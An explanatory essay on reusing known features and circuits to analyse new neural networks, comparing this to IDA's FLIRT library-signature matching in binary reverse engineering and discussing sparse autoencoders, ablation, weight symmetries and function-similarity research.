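# Recognition libraries for neural networks: reusing known features and circuits to analyse new models

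## The idea of a recognition library and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally and how its parts do it. Training produces a large set of numbers without explaining what they do, so researchers have to work that out themselves. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Programmers who do this have tools that recognise standard library functions by stored signatures, so they need to read only the remaining code. Interpretability researchers mostly lack such tools, and a recognition library for neural networks would provide one. It is a stored collection of known mechanisms, in which each entry pairs a test for finding the mechanism in a new system (its signature) with an explanation to attach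 when the test succeeds.

Without such a library, analysts start over with each model. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe the work involved in *Atlas-Alignment*. For each layer of each new model, analysts train a sparse autoencoder (a small auxiliary network that breaks the model's activity into nameable pieces), describe the pieces and validate the descriptions, which typically means processing billions of words and word fragments. They call this growing burden a "transparency tax". Much of the work is plausibly rediscovery. Any model trained on English text has to deal with apostrophes, surnames and repeated phrases, and somebody has probably already described how an earlier model does so.

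The proposal is a procedure with three steps:

1. Run every signature in the library against the new model and note which parts match a known mechanism.
2. Attach to each matched part the explanation that the library already holds.
3. Study the rest, the remainder, with whatever slower methods are available.

Matching is worthwhile only if running a signature takes far less effort than the original analysis did, and if known mechanisms turn up often enough to justify testing for them. An analyst who skips the matched parts and studies the rest is also relying on every attached explanation being true of the new model.

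### The periodic table

The idea goes back to work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative, based mainly on long study of one vision model, InceptionV1. They claimed that networks contain features, which correspond to understandable properties of the input; that weights connect these features into circuits; and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, which is known as universality. If universality held in the strongest sense, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features", catalogued across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". They also considered intermediate possibilities, in which some lessons carry over between models and others do not.

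They acknowledged that their evidence was thin. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between finely patterned and smooth areas, in the vision models AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Both are low-level features, where agreement between networks was least surprising because researchers already accepted that the first layers of vision models learn much the same filters.

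Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) adapted the phrase for language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Their table would hold neural circuits, and researchers could reference it automatically when interpreting a new model. Automatic reference turns a catalogue into a recognition library because it requires a test that a program can run. Gurnee and colleagues said the table depended on universality being largely true, but they found only modest support for this, with 1–5% of neurons recurring across models that differed only in their random starting point. They add that if circuits were completely different in every model, detailed manual work on them would make less sense, and the effort should go into automated methods instead.

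### The parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the surname Dursley, which is split into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley".

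At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as a vector looked up for the token itself, and each layer then adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) neurons:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the attention output and $f_i^l$ is the MLP output. For example, if a stream of three numbers starts as (1, 0, 2), the attention heads might add (0, 3, 0) to give (1, 3, 2), and the MLP might then add (0, 0, −2) to give (1, 3, 0). Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, as the MLP does here with the third number. Real streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers.

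Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. This makes models harder to compare, because the seventh number in one model's stream need not correspond to the seventh number in another's, even when both models compute the same thing.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. Its attention pattern determines how much it draws on each position. A separate set of weights determines what it takes from those positions and in what form it adds the result to the stream. For instance, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it, so the stream at "urs" then holds the information that "D" preceded it. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream.

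MLP neurons work within a single position. Neuron $j$ computes one number from the stream $x$, its activation $\sigma(w_{\text{in}}^{j} \cdot x + b^{j})$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that brings most negative values close to zero. It then adds its own output vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream. One GPT-2 neuron that Gurnee and colleagues describe activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. (The neuron has access only to its own position, so an attention head must have moved the information about the comma there first.)

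### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally. Rai and colleagues suggest that a model given the token "dog" may represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space, the space of vectors that a layer can produce. The more strongly the property is present, the further the layer's activation vector extends in that direction, and the contributions of several features add together.

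The word "feature" is otherwise hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary mixtures, such as one of "cat" and "car". Counting only what humans understand would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model has discovered but chemists have not. They tentatively settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition suits a recognition library, but "reliably" already assumes that features recur from one network to the next, which someone has to demonstrate before a library is worth building.

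Many neurons respond to more than one feature. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

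Packing features this way causes errors when they are read, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calculates for the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both fully active, reading feature 1 by projecting the vector onto its direction gives $1 + \cos 72^\circ \approx 1.31$ instead of 1. If the second active feature were a non-neighbour, 144° away, the reading would be about 0.19. These errors are tolerable as long as few features are active at once. They can also be much smaller in a real layer, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

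So a model may contain a great many feature directions, and no list of them comes with it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to learn the list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of coefficients $c$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

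$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the matrix $M$ is a learned direction $f_i$. The whole set of directions is the dictionary, and one entry in it is a latent. For Pythia-70M, whose stream has 512 dimensions, a dictionary of twice that size has 1,024 latents. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

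The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. This version uses the same matrix for the encoder and decoder, while many later SAEs learn a separate matrix for each.

The latents in a dictionary still need labels. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent from passages that activate it, then had a model predict the latent's activations on other text from the description alone. They scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Scores for the first five latents in one dictionary ranged from 0.57 (the number 5, with weaker activation on personal names and some nouns) to −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object"). If a library stores labels of this quality, their errors carry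 over into the analysis of every model matched against it.

### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The usual small example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues described in toy transformers in 2021. It continues text that has occurred before, and it consists of a previous-token head, an induction head and the connection between them. In the input "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the previous-token head records at "urs" that the token before it was "D". The induction head then attends from the final "D" back to "urs" and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

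A signature based only on activity shows at most that a part behaves as expected. To test whether the model depends on the part, researchers use ablation, in which they remove the part's contribution and observe how the output changes. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that activates on apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the residual stream, the model's prediction of a following "s", as in "let's", fell more than any other prediction.

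The result of an ablation depends a good deal on what replaces the removed contribution. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a switch that multiplies the output of a head or an MLP block by 1 or 0 before it reaches the stream, which leaves the weights untouched. A zero may never have occurred there in training, so the model's output can deteriorate for reasons unrelated to the component's function. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation and is usually safer, but it can still fail. Rai and colleagues explain that if a component's activations lie on a circle, their mean sits at the centre, where no real activation falls. Resampling ablation avoids this by using the component's activation from another real input.

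Ablation also needs a control, since removing a large part of a model is likely to do some damage whatever the part is for. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that in Pythia-2.8B, ablating a group of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1% of the effect under study, while ablating an equally large set drawn from the other heads destroyed 2.9%. Ablating a control set matched by layer destroyed 90.5%, but that set shared 222 heads with the group, so it could hardly serve as a control.

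Even a well-controlled ablation tests only whether a component is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers copy its activation from one run into another. For example, they give the model a prompt about the capital of Italy, replace the component's activation with the one from a prompt about the capital of France, and measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

### What a library holds and how matching fails

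A recognition library can hold two kinds of entry, circuits and dictionary features. An entry for a circuit records its components, how they connect and what they compute, and its signature might be an attention score or a property of the weights. An entry for a dictionary feature records a direction and its label. One model's directions have no meaning in another model's coordinates, so matching a feature requires a map between the two coordinate systems. Puri and colleagues fit such a map by running the same text through both models. A matched feature shows what information is present in the new model, but explaining how the model obtains or uses that information requires a circuit.

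Matching can produce two kinds of error. One is a false match, in which a part gets the label of a known mechanism but is something else. Olah and colleagues imagine a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies. Both would be active on many of the same images, so a signature based on correlated activity could easily confuse them.

A missed match occurs when the new model contains the known mechanism but the signature fails to detect it, often because the model arranges the mechanism differently. In InceptionV1, for example, one layer has a neuron that detects cars from wheels and windows, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. A signature that looks for a single car neuron would succeed in one layer and fail in the next. Dictionaries can also split a feature across several latents. The apostrophe latent, for example, ignores the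 apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't", for which the dictionary has separate latents. Attention heads are also unreliable as units. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers trained on artificial sequences whose structure is known in advance, and finds that independent computations need not sit in separate heads, because the task constrains only the heads' combined contribution.

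A missed match wastes the analyst's time. The mechanism stays in the remainder, and somebody analyses it again and may recognise it at the end. A false match does more harm and is harder to notice, because people stop studying a part once it has an explanation, even a wrong one. Suppose a library matches 900 of a model's 1,000 heads and 99% of those matches are right. The analyst has saved a great deal of work, but nine heads now have wrong explanations and look no different from the other 891. A stricter signature would reject some of the nine, but also some true matches. Ablating every matched head would catch others, but it would take 900 more experiments and so reduce the work saved.

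## How signature libraries recognise known code in binaries

A compiler translates each function in a program's source code into machine instructions, which are sequences of bytes. Most programs also use functions from libraries that someone else compiled earlier, for example to print text or open a file. In static linking, a tool called the linker copies the needed library functions into the program file. The developer may then strip the file, which deletes the functions' names. The program runs as before, but a reverse engineer who opens it sees a long list of nameless functions, with nothing to mark which ones came from libraries.

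*IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* puts the average share of library functions in real programs at 50%. It was published by Hex-Rays, the company that makes IDA, a disassembler, which turns a program's bytes back into readable instructions. With one well-known compiler, a program that only prints "Hello, world!" contained 58 library functions and one function of its own. A medium-sized Windows program in C++ calls between 1,000 and 2,500 library functions. The 50% estimate gives only a rough idea of how much work a recogniser can save, because it comes from an account of 1990s software and Hex-Rays does not describe the programs behind it.

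The recogniser is FLIRT (Fast Library Identification and Recognition Technology). It first appeared in IDA 3.6 in 1996, according to Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0*, and its basic method is still in use.

### How FLIRT builds a signature

Some of a library function's bytes can differ from one program to the next, so a checksum of the whole function cannot reliably identify it in a new program. An instruction that calls another function contains that function's address, which is not yet fixed when the library is compiled. The compiler writes zeros in place of the address and records their position in a table. The linker later replaces the zeros with the real address, which usually differs between programs.

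FLIRT ignores these variable bytes. Its signature for a function begins with a pattern made up of the function's first 32 bytes, with wildcards in place of the variable ones. One pattern in the documentation starts with the bytes `55 8B EC 0E FF 76 04`, followed by five wildcards and then `59 59 5D C3`.

IDA checks at every byte of the program whether a known function could start there. Comparing each position with thousands of patterns one by one would be slow, so the signature file stores the patterns in a tree. Four of the documentation's example functions start with `55 8B EC`. The tree stores those three bytes once, then branches to `0E` for one function and `1E` for the other three. A mismatch at any branch rules out every function beyond it, so the number of comparisons grows logarithmically with the number of functions.

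The first 32 bytes are often too few to tell functions apart. In one library, `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions, and `access`, which checks them, have identical 32-byte patterns. The signature therefore also includes a CRC16, a 16-bit checksum of the bytes from the 33rd up to the next variable byte. It covers 20 bytes in `chmod` and 18 in `access`, and the two checksums differ.

The checksum cannot distinguish `tolower` from `toupper`, which convert a letter to lower or upper case. The two functions have identical patterns, and the checksum covers only the three bytes between the pattern and the next variable byte, which are also the same in both. For such cases, the signature file stores a later position where the functions differ. Here that position is 12 bytes further on, where `tolower` has the byte `00` and `toupper` has `FF`.

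`strupr` and `strlwr`, which convert whole strings, have no such position. Their code is the same except that `strupr` calls `toupper` and `strlwr` calls `tolower`, and the pattern ignores the address in a call because it is variable. The signature instead records the name of the called function. IDA can use that name only after it has recognised `toupper` or `tolower`, so it leaves the decision to a second pass. One missed match can therefore cause another. If IDA fails to recognise `tolower`, it may also fail to recognise `strlwr`, even though the bytes of `strlwr` match the pattern.

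None of these checks distinguishes `remove` from `unlink`. Both functions delete a file, and in the documentation's example their code is identical. Hex-Rays calls this a collision and reports that collisions are frequent in standard libraries, especially those for C++. Whoever builds the signature file has to decide by hand which of the colliding functions to keep. The choice hardly matters for `remove` and `unlink`, because the analyst can learn what the code does from either name.

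### Why FLIRT leaves some functions unnamed

Hex-Rays designed FLIRT on the principle that a false match is worse than a missed one. Its example is a function with five instructions that do little more than set a result to zero and return. A library might contain such a function under an informative name, but many unrelated functions compile to the same instructions. If the signature file included the library function, IDA would give all of them that name.

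FLIRT leaves out functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer to something with a name. If a short function contains such a reference, its signature must include the reference, which prevents some false matches but also causes some missed ones. This loss matters because short functions can be important. Borland's C++ library for OS/2 has 20 functions, including `read` and `write`, that consist only of a call or jump to another function.

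Hex-Rays also keeps a separate signature file for each compiler, so a function from one compiler's library is less likely to match a lookalike from another's. IDA chooses the file by examining the program's entry point, where each compiler places its own start-up code. A special set of signatures identifies the compiler from that code.

A signature file is typically 100 to 500 times smaller than the library it describes. The file for version 2 of MFC, a Microsoft library for Windows programs, contained 33,634 function names in about 700 kilobytes after compression, or 21 bytes per function. Most of the content is the names. Signature files contain none of the library's code, so Hex-Rays can distribute them without infringing copyright.

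FLIRT's accuracy is much less well documented than its method. Hex-Rays reports that FLIRT recognised all but one of the 59 functions in the "Hello, world!" program, missing only a single jump instruction, and made no false matches. That program is too small to establish a low error rate. A reverse engineer writing for Google Cloud got similar results on a stripped Go program. IDA renamed most of its functions, and the few it missed either had patterns that conflicted with others or were shorter than six bytes. The same signatures also gave good coverage of other programs from the same tutorial series, but those programs shared much of their library code.

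### What happens when the bytes change

Wildcards cover the changes that a linker makes to addresses, but some linkers change instructions too. For example, they may replace one long-distance call with three shorter instructions that have the same effect, so the stored pattern no longer matches.

A new version of the library or compiler can change many more bytes, and so can a different optimisation level, the setting for how much the compiler does to make the program fast. The usual remedy is to add more signatures. With IDA 9.0, Hex-Rays released thousands of them, covering Go versions 1.10 to 1.23, Rust versions 1.77 to 1.81, and common Linux libraries on eleven processor architectures. An analyst may not know which libraries a program contains, so Hex-Rays' *Overview* describes a tool in IDA that tries many signature files and suggests the ones that fit. Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.1* added a feature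 that detects which version of Rust a program was written in and creates signatures for it.

Analysts can also make signatures for unpublished code. After working through one build of a program, they can export the names as signatures and apply them to the next build. The compiler settings should not have changed too much between releases, according to Hex-Rays' *Makesig*, the documentation for this feature.

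How much a compiled function can differ from a known one and still be recognised depends on what changed. For *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem*, Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues (2022) compiled seven open-source projects with four versions each of the compilers GCC and Clang. They used five optimisation levels and targeted three processor architectures in 32-bit and 64-bit form, which produced 26.8 million functions. They counted two compiled functions as a match if both came from the same source code, then measured how well different methods distinguish matching pairs from others.

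To study one change at a time, they used two fuzzy hashes, which, unlike ordinary checksums, give similar values for similar inputs. Catalog1 works on a function's raw bytes. The simplest version of FunctionSimSearch they tried works on the function's control-flow graph, which shows its blocks of consecutive instructions and the jumps between them. Each score below is the probability that a method rates a random matching pair as more similar than a random non-matching pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

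| What differs between the two versions | Raw bytes (Catalog1) | Control-flow graph (FunctionSimSearch) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler version | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Optimisation level | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Compiler family | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 32-bit or 64-bit | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Processor architecture | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Any combination of these | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The best representation of code for matching depends on what has changed. Raw bytes work very well when only the compiler version changes, but they are useless when the processor changes, because different processors encode the same operation in different bytes. Control-flow graphs work better than raw bytes across processors, but worse for most changes within one processor.

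These results are probably optimistic for ordinary programs. Marcelli and colleagues excluded the 18.2 million of 26.8 million functions that had fewer than five blocks, so they did not test the short functions that also cause problems for FLIRT. They also switched off inlining, a common optimisation that can remove a function's boundaries. In addition, a fuzzy hash tolerates a few changed bytes, whereas a FLIRT pattern allows changes only at its wildcards.

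### Matching similar code

Several newer tools look for functions that resemble a known one instead of requiring the same bytes. Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering tool from the US National Security Agency, includes both approaches. Function ID looks up a hash of a function's instructions in a database, which is still exact matching. BSim uses the decompiler to extract features of what a function does, then searches for functions with similar features, which makes it less sensitive to the compiler or processor.

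BinDiff has the narrower purpose of comparing two binaries directly, such as two builds of one program. It matches parts of their graphs of instructions and calls. A function that is hard to identify on its own may be easy to identify once BinDiff has matched the surrounding functions. A library of isolated functions provides much less of this context, and a new program may call the same library function from entirely different places.

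Other researchers train neural networks to measure how similar functions are. Marcelli and colleagues reimplemented one such network by researchers at DeepMind and Google. Its input is a function's control-flow graph, with counts of the instruction types in each block. The network passes information between connected blocks, then combines the result into one vector for the whole function. It learns to give similar vectors to functions compiled from the same source code and dissimilar vectors to other functions. An analyst can then compute an unknown function's vector and search a database for the nearest labelled vectors.

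When the compiler, its version, the optimisation level and the processor could all vary, this network scored 0.87, compared with 0.70 for the graph hash and 0.55 for raw bytes. But scores based on pairs overstate how well the method would work in a library, where one correct entry competes with many wrong ones. When Marcelli and colleagues mixed each correct match with 100 incorrect candidates, the network ranked the correct one first only 44% of the time, compared with 9% for raw bytes.

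CodeCMR, a system from Tencent, did much better. It also uses the text strings and numbers in a function, and it ranked the correct candidate first 83% of the time. However, its developers ran the test themselves, on a subset of the data. Marcelli and colleagues said the approach would be promising if independent studies confirmed the result.

They also tried a practical task, finding four vulnerable functions from the encryption library OpenSSL in the firmware of a Netgear router. When the researchers searched with versions compiled for an ordinary PC processor, the network ranked the correct answers 3rd, 32nd, 1st and 18th. A person checking the candidates in order would have found all four fairly soon, but a program that automatically accepted the first candidate would have picked the wrong function in three of the four searches.

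Similarity matching can therefore reduce missed matches, but unlike FLIRT, it needs supervision when attaching labels. *A Large Scale Study of AI based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (2025) adds another reason for caution, arguing that earlier evaluations relied on small or low-quality datasets and did not analyse realistic applications.

Exact signatures are still used alongside these methods. Hex-Rays' *2026 product direction priorities* (2026) includes plans for a "Knowledge Engine" that would combine FLIRT with matching at three more abstract levels and explain why each match occurred. With FLIRT 2.0 signatures, IDA can name data as well as functions by following the references in library code it has already matched.

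### When a function has no boundaries

Inlining causes a different kind of failure. When a compiler inlines a function, it replaces a call to that function with a copy of the function's instructions, which avoids the overhead of the call and often allows further optimisation. The copied instructions become part of the calling function, and the original may no longer exist as a separate function in the binary.

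*1-to-1 or 1-to-n?* (Jia, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Linux. The function `scm_send` had a known vulnerability, so an analyst might want to find every binary that contains it. In one binary, the compiler had merged another function into `scm_send`, then merged `scm_send` into its caller, `netlink_sendmsg`. A search for a single function resembling `scm_send` would miss the vulnerable code, because the binary function that contained it combined code from several source functions.

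Inlining is common in optimised binaries. Across 51 packages from the GNU project, Jia and colleagues found inlined code in 2.7% of binary functions at the lowest optimisation level and 39.3% at the highest. The share was 57.9% in a release build of the browser Chromium. It exceeded 70% in one set of GNU tools compiled with both the highest optimisation level and link-time optimisation, which lets the compiler inline functions across separately compiled files.

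High optimisation levels change code in other ways too, so Jia and colleagues separated functions containing inlined code from those without it. They used CodeCMR to find the source function for each binary function. As optimisation increased from the lowest level to the highest, its success rate fell only slightly for functions without inlined code, but by about 30% for those with it. CodeCMR ranked the correct source first in almost 80% of cases when the inlined code was shorter than the function's own code, but its success rate fell to zero when the inlined code was longer.

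Functions that the compiler had inlined, or copied into the functions that call them, were even harder to find. In a test on reused open-source code at the highest optimisation level, CodeCMR gave an average similarity of 58% to functions that had remained separate and 6% to inlined ones. Some researchers try to predict which functions a compiler will inline and merge them into their callers before searching, but Jia and colleagues found that two such strategies missed nearly 40% of the inlined functions.

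FLIRT avoids much of this problem when it looks for standard library functions. The library's vendor has already compiled them, so the linker normally copies each one as a unit. Jia and colleagues excluded library functions from their measurements. Link-time optimisation can weaken this protection, though, and compilers often insert small library functions such as `strlen`, which returns a string's length, directly into the calling code. Some tools keep special signatures for these common cases.

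Developers can also increase inlining on purpose. LLVM, the compiler toolchain that includes Clang, decides whether to inline a function by comparing a score with a threshold that anyone can change through ordinary settings. Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues combined such settings in *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (2025) to raise the inlining ratio to as much as 79.64%. They trained 20 machine-learning models on five kinds of binary analysis, including similarity detection and malware detection. Models that relied on a program's instructions and graphs could be highly sensitive to the change. Malware developers could therefore avoid recognition by recompiling with different settings, without altering the source code or the compiler.

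### The conditions for exact matching

Exact signatures work as well as they do because static linking copies code. The function in the program and the one behind the signature come from the same library file, so an agreement over dozens of bytes is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If two programmers independently wrote functions to convert text to lower case, the bytes would probably differ, and a signature made from one function would not recognise the other. (Two separately trained neural networks are closer to the second situation than the first.)

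The copied code also needs clear boundaries. A compiled function normally moves as one piece and starts at a definite address, where the pattern can begin. But FLIRT sometimes has to handle data stored among the instructions, and Hex-Rays found it difficult to mark all the data names in a large modern library.

The sources of variation must be known before matching begins. The compiler's table lists the bytes that the linker will fill in, so FLIRT can ignore those bytes and require every other byte in the pattern to match. Larger changes need new signatures. Hex-Rays can prepare these in advance because compilers and libraries come in numbered releases, each of which it can obtain and process.

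Finally, somebody must already have explained the function. FLIRT adds a name and sometimes a comment, but it does not describe the function's arguments or behaviour. The name `strlwr` is enough because the library's documentation explains what it does, so an analyst can usually move on without reading the function's machine instructions. A name that an analyst carries over from an earlier project has no such documentation and may preserve that analyst's mistakes.

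## When two models can be said to contain the same mechanism

FLIRT works because linkers copy library code into programs, so a match between binaries is evidence of common origin. Separately trained language models each start from their own random weights, and if two of them have an induction head, each learned it independently. A match between them is evidence of convergence, which can be partial, since two mechanisms may produce the same output but compute it differently. Anyone writing a signature for networks therefore has to decide how much agreement counts as a match.

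Fine-tuned models are an intermediate case. Fine-tuning continues the training of a base model, so the new model inherits the base model's weights and coordinates. It makes sense to compare the 300th neuron in a layer directly with the 300th neuron in the same layer of the base model, because one descends from the other. But fine-tuning can change every weight a little, so an exact match is unlikely, and a neuron's function may change even though its position doesn't. An analyst can use the base model to decide where to look for a known mechanism, but can't assume that the old explanation still applies.

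### Why comparing weights number by number fails

The weights of separately trained models can look unrelated even if the models compute exactly the same function. Take an MLP with two neurons, no biases and the ReLU function. Each row below belongs to one neuron, with its input weights on the left and its output vector on the right:

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

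For the input (3, 1), the top neuron's activation is 3 − 1 = 2, so it adds 2 × (2, 0) = (4, 0). The bottom neuron's activation is 1, so it adds (1, 5). The total is (5, 5). Now swap the neurons:

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The total is still (5, 5), and it would also stay the same for any other input, even though all eight numbers have changed. A layer of 1,000 neurons can be ordered in more than $10^{2500}$ ways. Reordering at least leaves each neuron intact, so a program can try to undo it by pairing neurons that are active on the same inputs.

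The rotation of the residual stream that Elhage and colleagues described is more disruptive because it mixes the coordinates. Write the stream as a row vector $h$ and let $U$ be a rotation, so that $UU^T = I$. Replace $h$ by $hU$, every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by $U^TW$, and every matrix $V$ that writes to it by $VU$. A reading matrix then receives the same information as before, and a written output $zV$ arrives already rotated:

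$$(hU)(U^TW) = hW, \qquad hU + zVU = (h + zV)U$$

For example, a quarter turn changes the input from (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and the top neuron's input weights from (1, −1) to (1, 1). The activation is −1 + 3 = 2, as before.

The model also normalises the stream before each layer reads it, and this step has to tolerate the rotation. *ARO* (2026) points out that RMSNorm, a common normalisation that divides the stream by its root-mean-square size, does so, since a rotation leaves that size unchanged. (RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which has to be absorbed into the next matrix first.)

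Attention heads have a further freedom of their own. A head multiplies the stream at one position by $W_Q$ to get a query, and the stream at another by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the two is the attention score. For any invertible matrix $R$, replace $W_Q$ by $W_QR$ and $W_K$ by $W_KR^{-T}$, the inverse of $R$ transposed. For streams $x$ and $y$, the score becomes

$$(xW_QR)(yW_KR^{-T})^T = xW_QRR^{-1}W_K^Ty^T = xW_QW_K^Ty^T$$

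which is the original score. With numbers, the query (2, 1) and the key (1, 3) have a score of 5. If $R$ doubles the first coordinate of the query and halves the second, the query becomes (4, 0.5), the key becomes (0.5, 6), and the score is still 5. But the cosine of the angle between query and key has fallen from 0.71 to 0.21. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show how this can mislead. A memory-saving method called KeyDiff discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so it could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function.

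Rotary position embeddings, which many recent models use, restrict this freedom. They group a head's coordinates into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens, and $R$ preserves it at every distance only if $R$ commutes with all these rotations. Yao and colleagues show that each pair can still turn by its own angle and stretch by its own factor, provided the key shrinks by the same factor. In a head with 64 coordinates, that cuts the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64. The example above stretched the two coordinates of a pair by different amounts, which is no longer possible, but different pairs can still stretch differently, so lengths and cosines remain unreliable. Rotary embeddings do not affect the weights that determine what a head copies, so those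 weights keep their full rotational freedom, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes.

A rotation can change every number at once, so wildcards like FLIRT's would not help here. One alternative is to compare quantities that stay the same however the head's internal coordinates are chosen, such as $W_QW_K^T$. Another is to align the models first. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) computes the rotation that brings one model's query and key weights as close as possible to the other's. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (2024) instead rotates a model to a standard orientation calculated from its own weights.

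### Five grades of sameness

These symmetries relate models that compute exactly the same function. Two separately trained language models never do, so even a perfect alignment leaves differences, and a library needs a looser standard. Researchers use at least five such standards, often without saying which one they mean.

*Same behaviour* means the models give the same output for the same input. Two models might both continue "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D" with "urs", one by copying from earlier in the text and the other because it has memorised the name from the novels. Testing both with an invented surname would reveal the difference.

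*Activity on the same inputs* is a test for internal parts. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the transformer Pythia-160M with a Mamba model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They trained sparse autoencoders on both, ran a million tokens through them, and paired each Pythia latent with the Mamba latent whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Correlations close to 1 mostly came from simple latents, such as those active on a single token. Latents with more complex meanings often scored between 0.3 and 0.8, perhaps because the paired latents shared a theme but differed in how strongly they responded to each example. A strict threshold would miss many of these pairs, while a loose one would treat different features, such as Olah and colleagues' fur and dog-body detectors, as the same.

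*Same direction after a linear map* is a claim about a whole layer. Researchers fit one linear map from one model's activations to the other's, then check whether each feature's mapped direction matches its counterpart's. Because the same map has to work for every feature, a chance match between two parts is less likely to pass. Suppose two networks both arrange the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle, but one places consecutive numbers 3 positions apart and the other 17. Both arrangements keep all the numbers distinct, but no linear map turns one into the other.

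A map flexible enough to match any activations is weak evidence that two models share a mechanism. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier result that if a layer has at least as many dimensions as the sample has inputs, an invertible linear map can generally match any two sets of activations. Researchers therefore need many inputs, and should test the map on inputs they did not use to fit it. A library that stores both the direction that represents a feature and the weights that detect it also needs to convert them differently. If a map doubles a coordinate, a feature direction along it doubles too, but the detecting weight has to halve to give the same reading.

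*Same causal effect* means that intervening on the two parts changes the models' outputs in the same way. Two models could both have a direction for French text, while only one uses it to choose French words. A linear map would match the two directions, but ablating them would affect the choice of French words only in the model that uses its direction for this.

Two models use the *same algorithm* only if they compute the same intermediate results, each from the others in the same way. For example, two attention heads might both raise the probability of "urs", one by copying whatever followed the last "D" and the other by copying the rarest word fragment so far. Ablating either head could have the same effect on the Dursley sentence, even though the heads follow different rules.

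Whether two models contain the same mechanism depends on the level at which the mechanism is described. Wang and colleagues found an induction circuit in Mamba that resembles the one in transformers, except that Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position later. Both circuits can be described as copying repeated text, but a signature that specifies the position where transformers write this information would miss the circuit in Mamba.

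| Kind of signature | What a match can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on test prompts | Same behaviour on those prompts | How the model produces them |
| Attention score or correlated activations | Activity on the same inputs | Whether the part affects the output |
| Map fitted between two layers | Same direction after a linear map | Whether the new model uses the direction |
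| Ablation, or copying activations between runs | Same causal effect on the tested inputs | How the part produces the effect |
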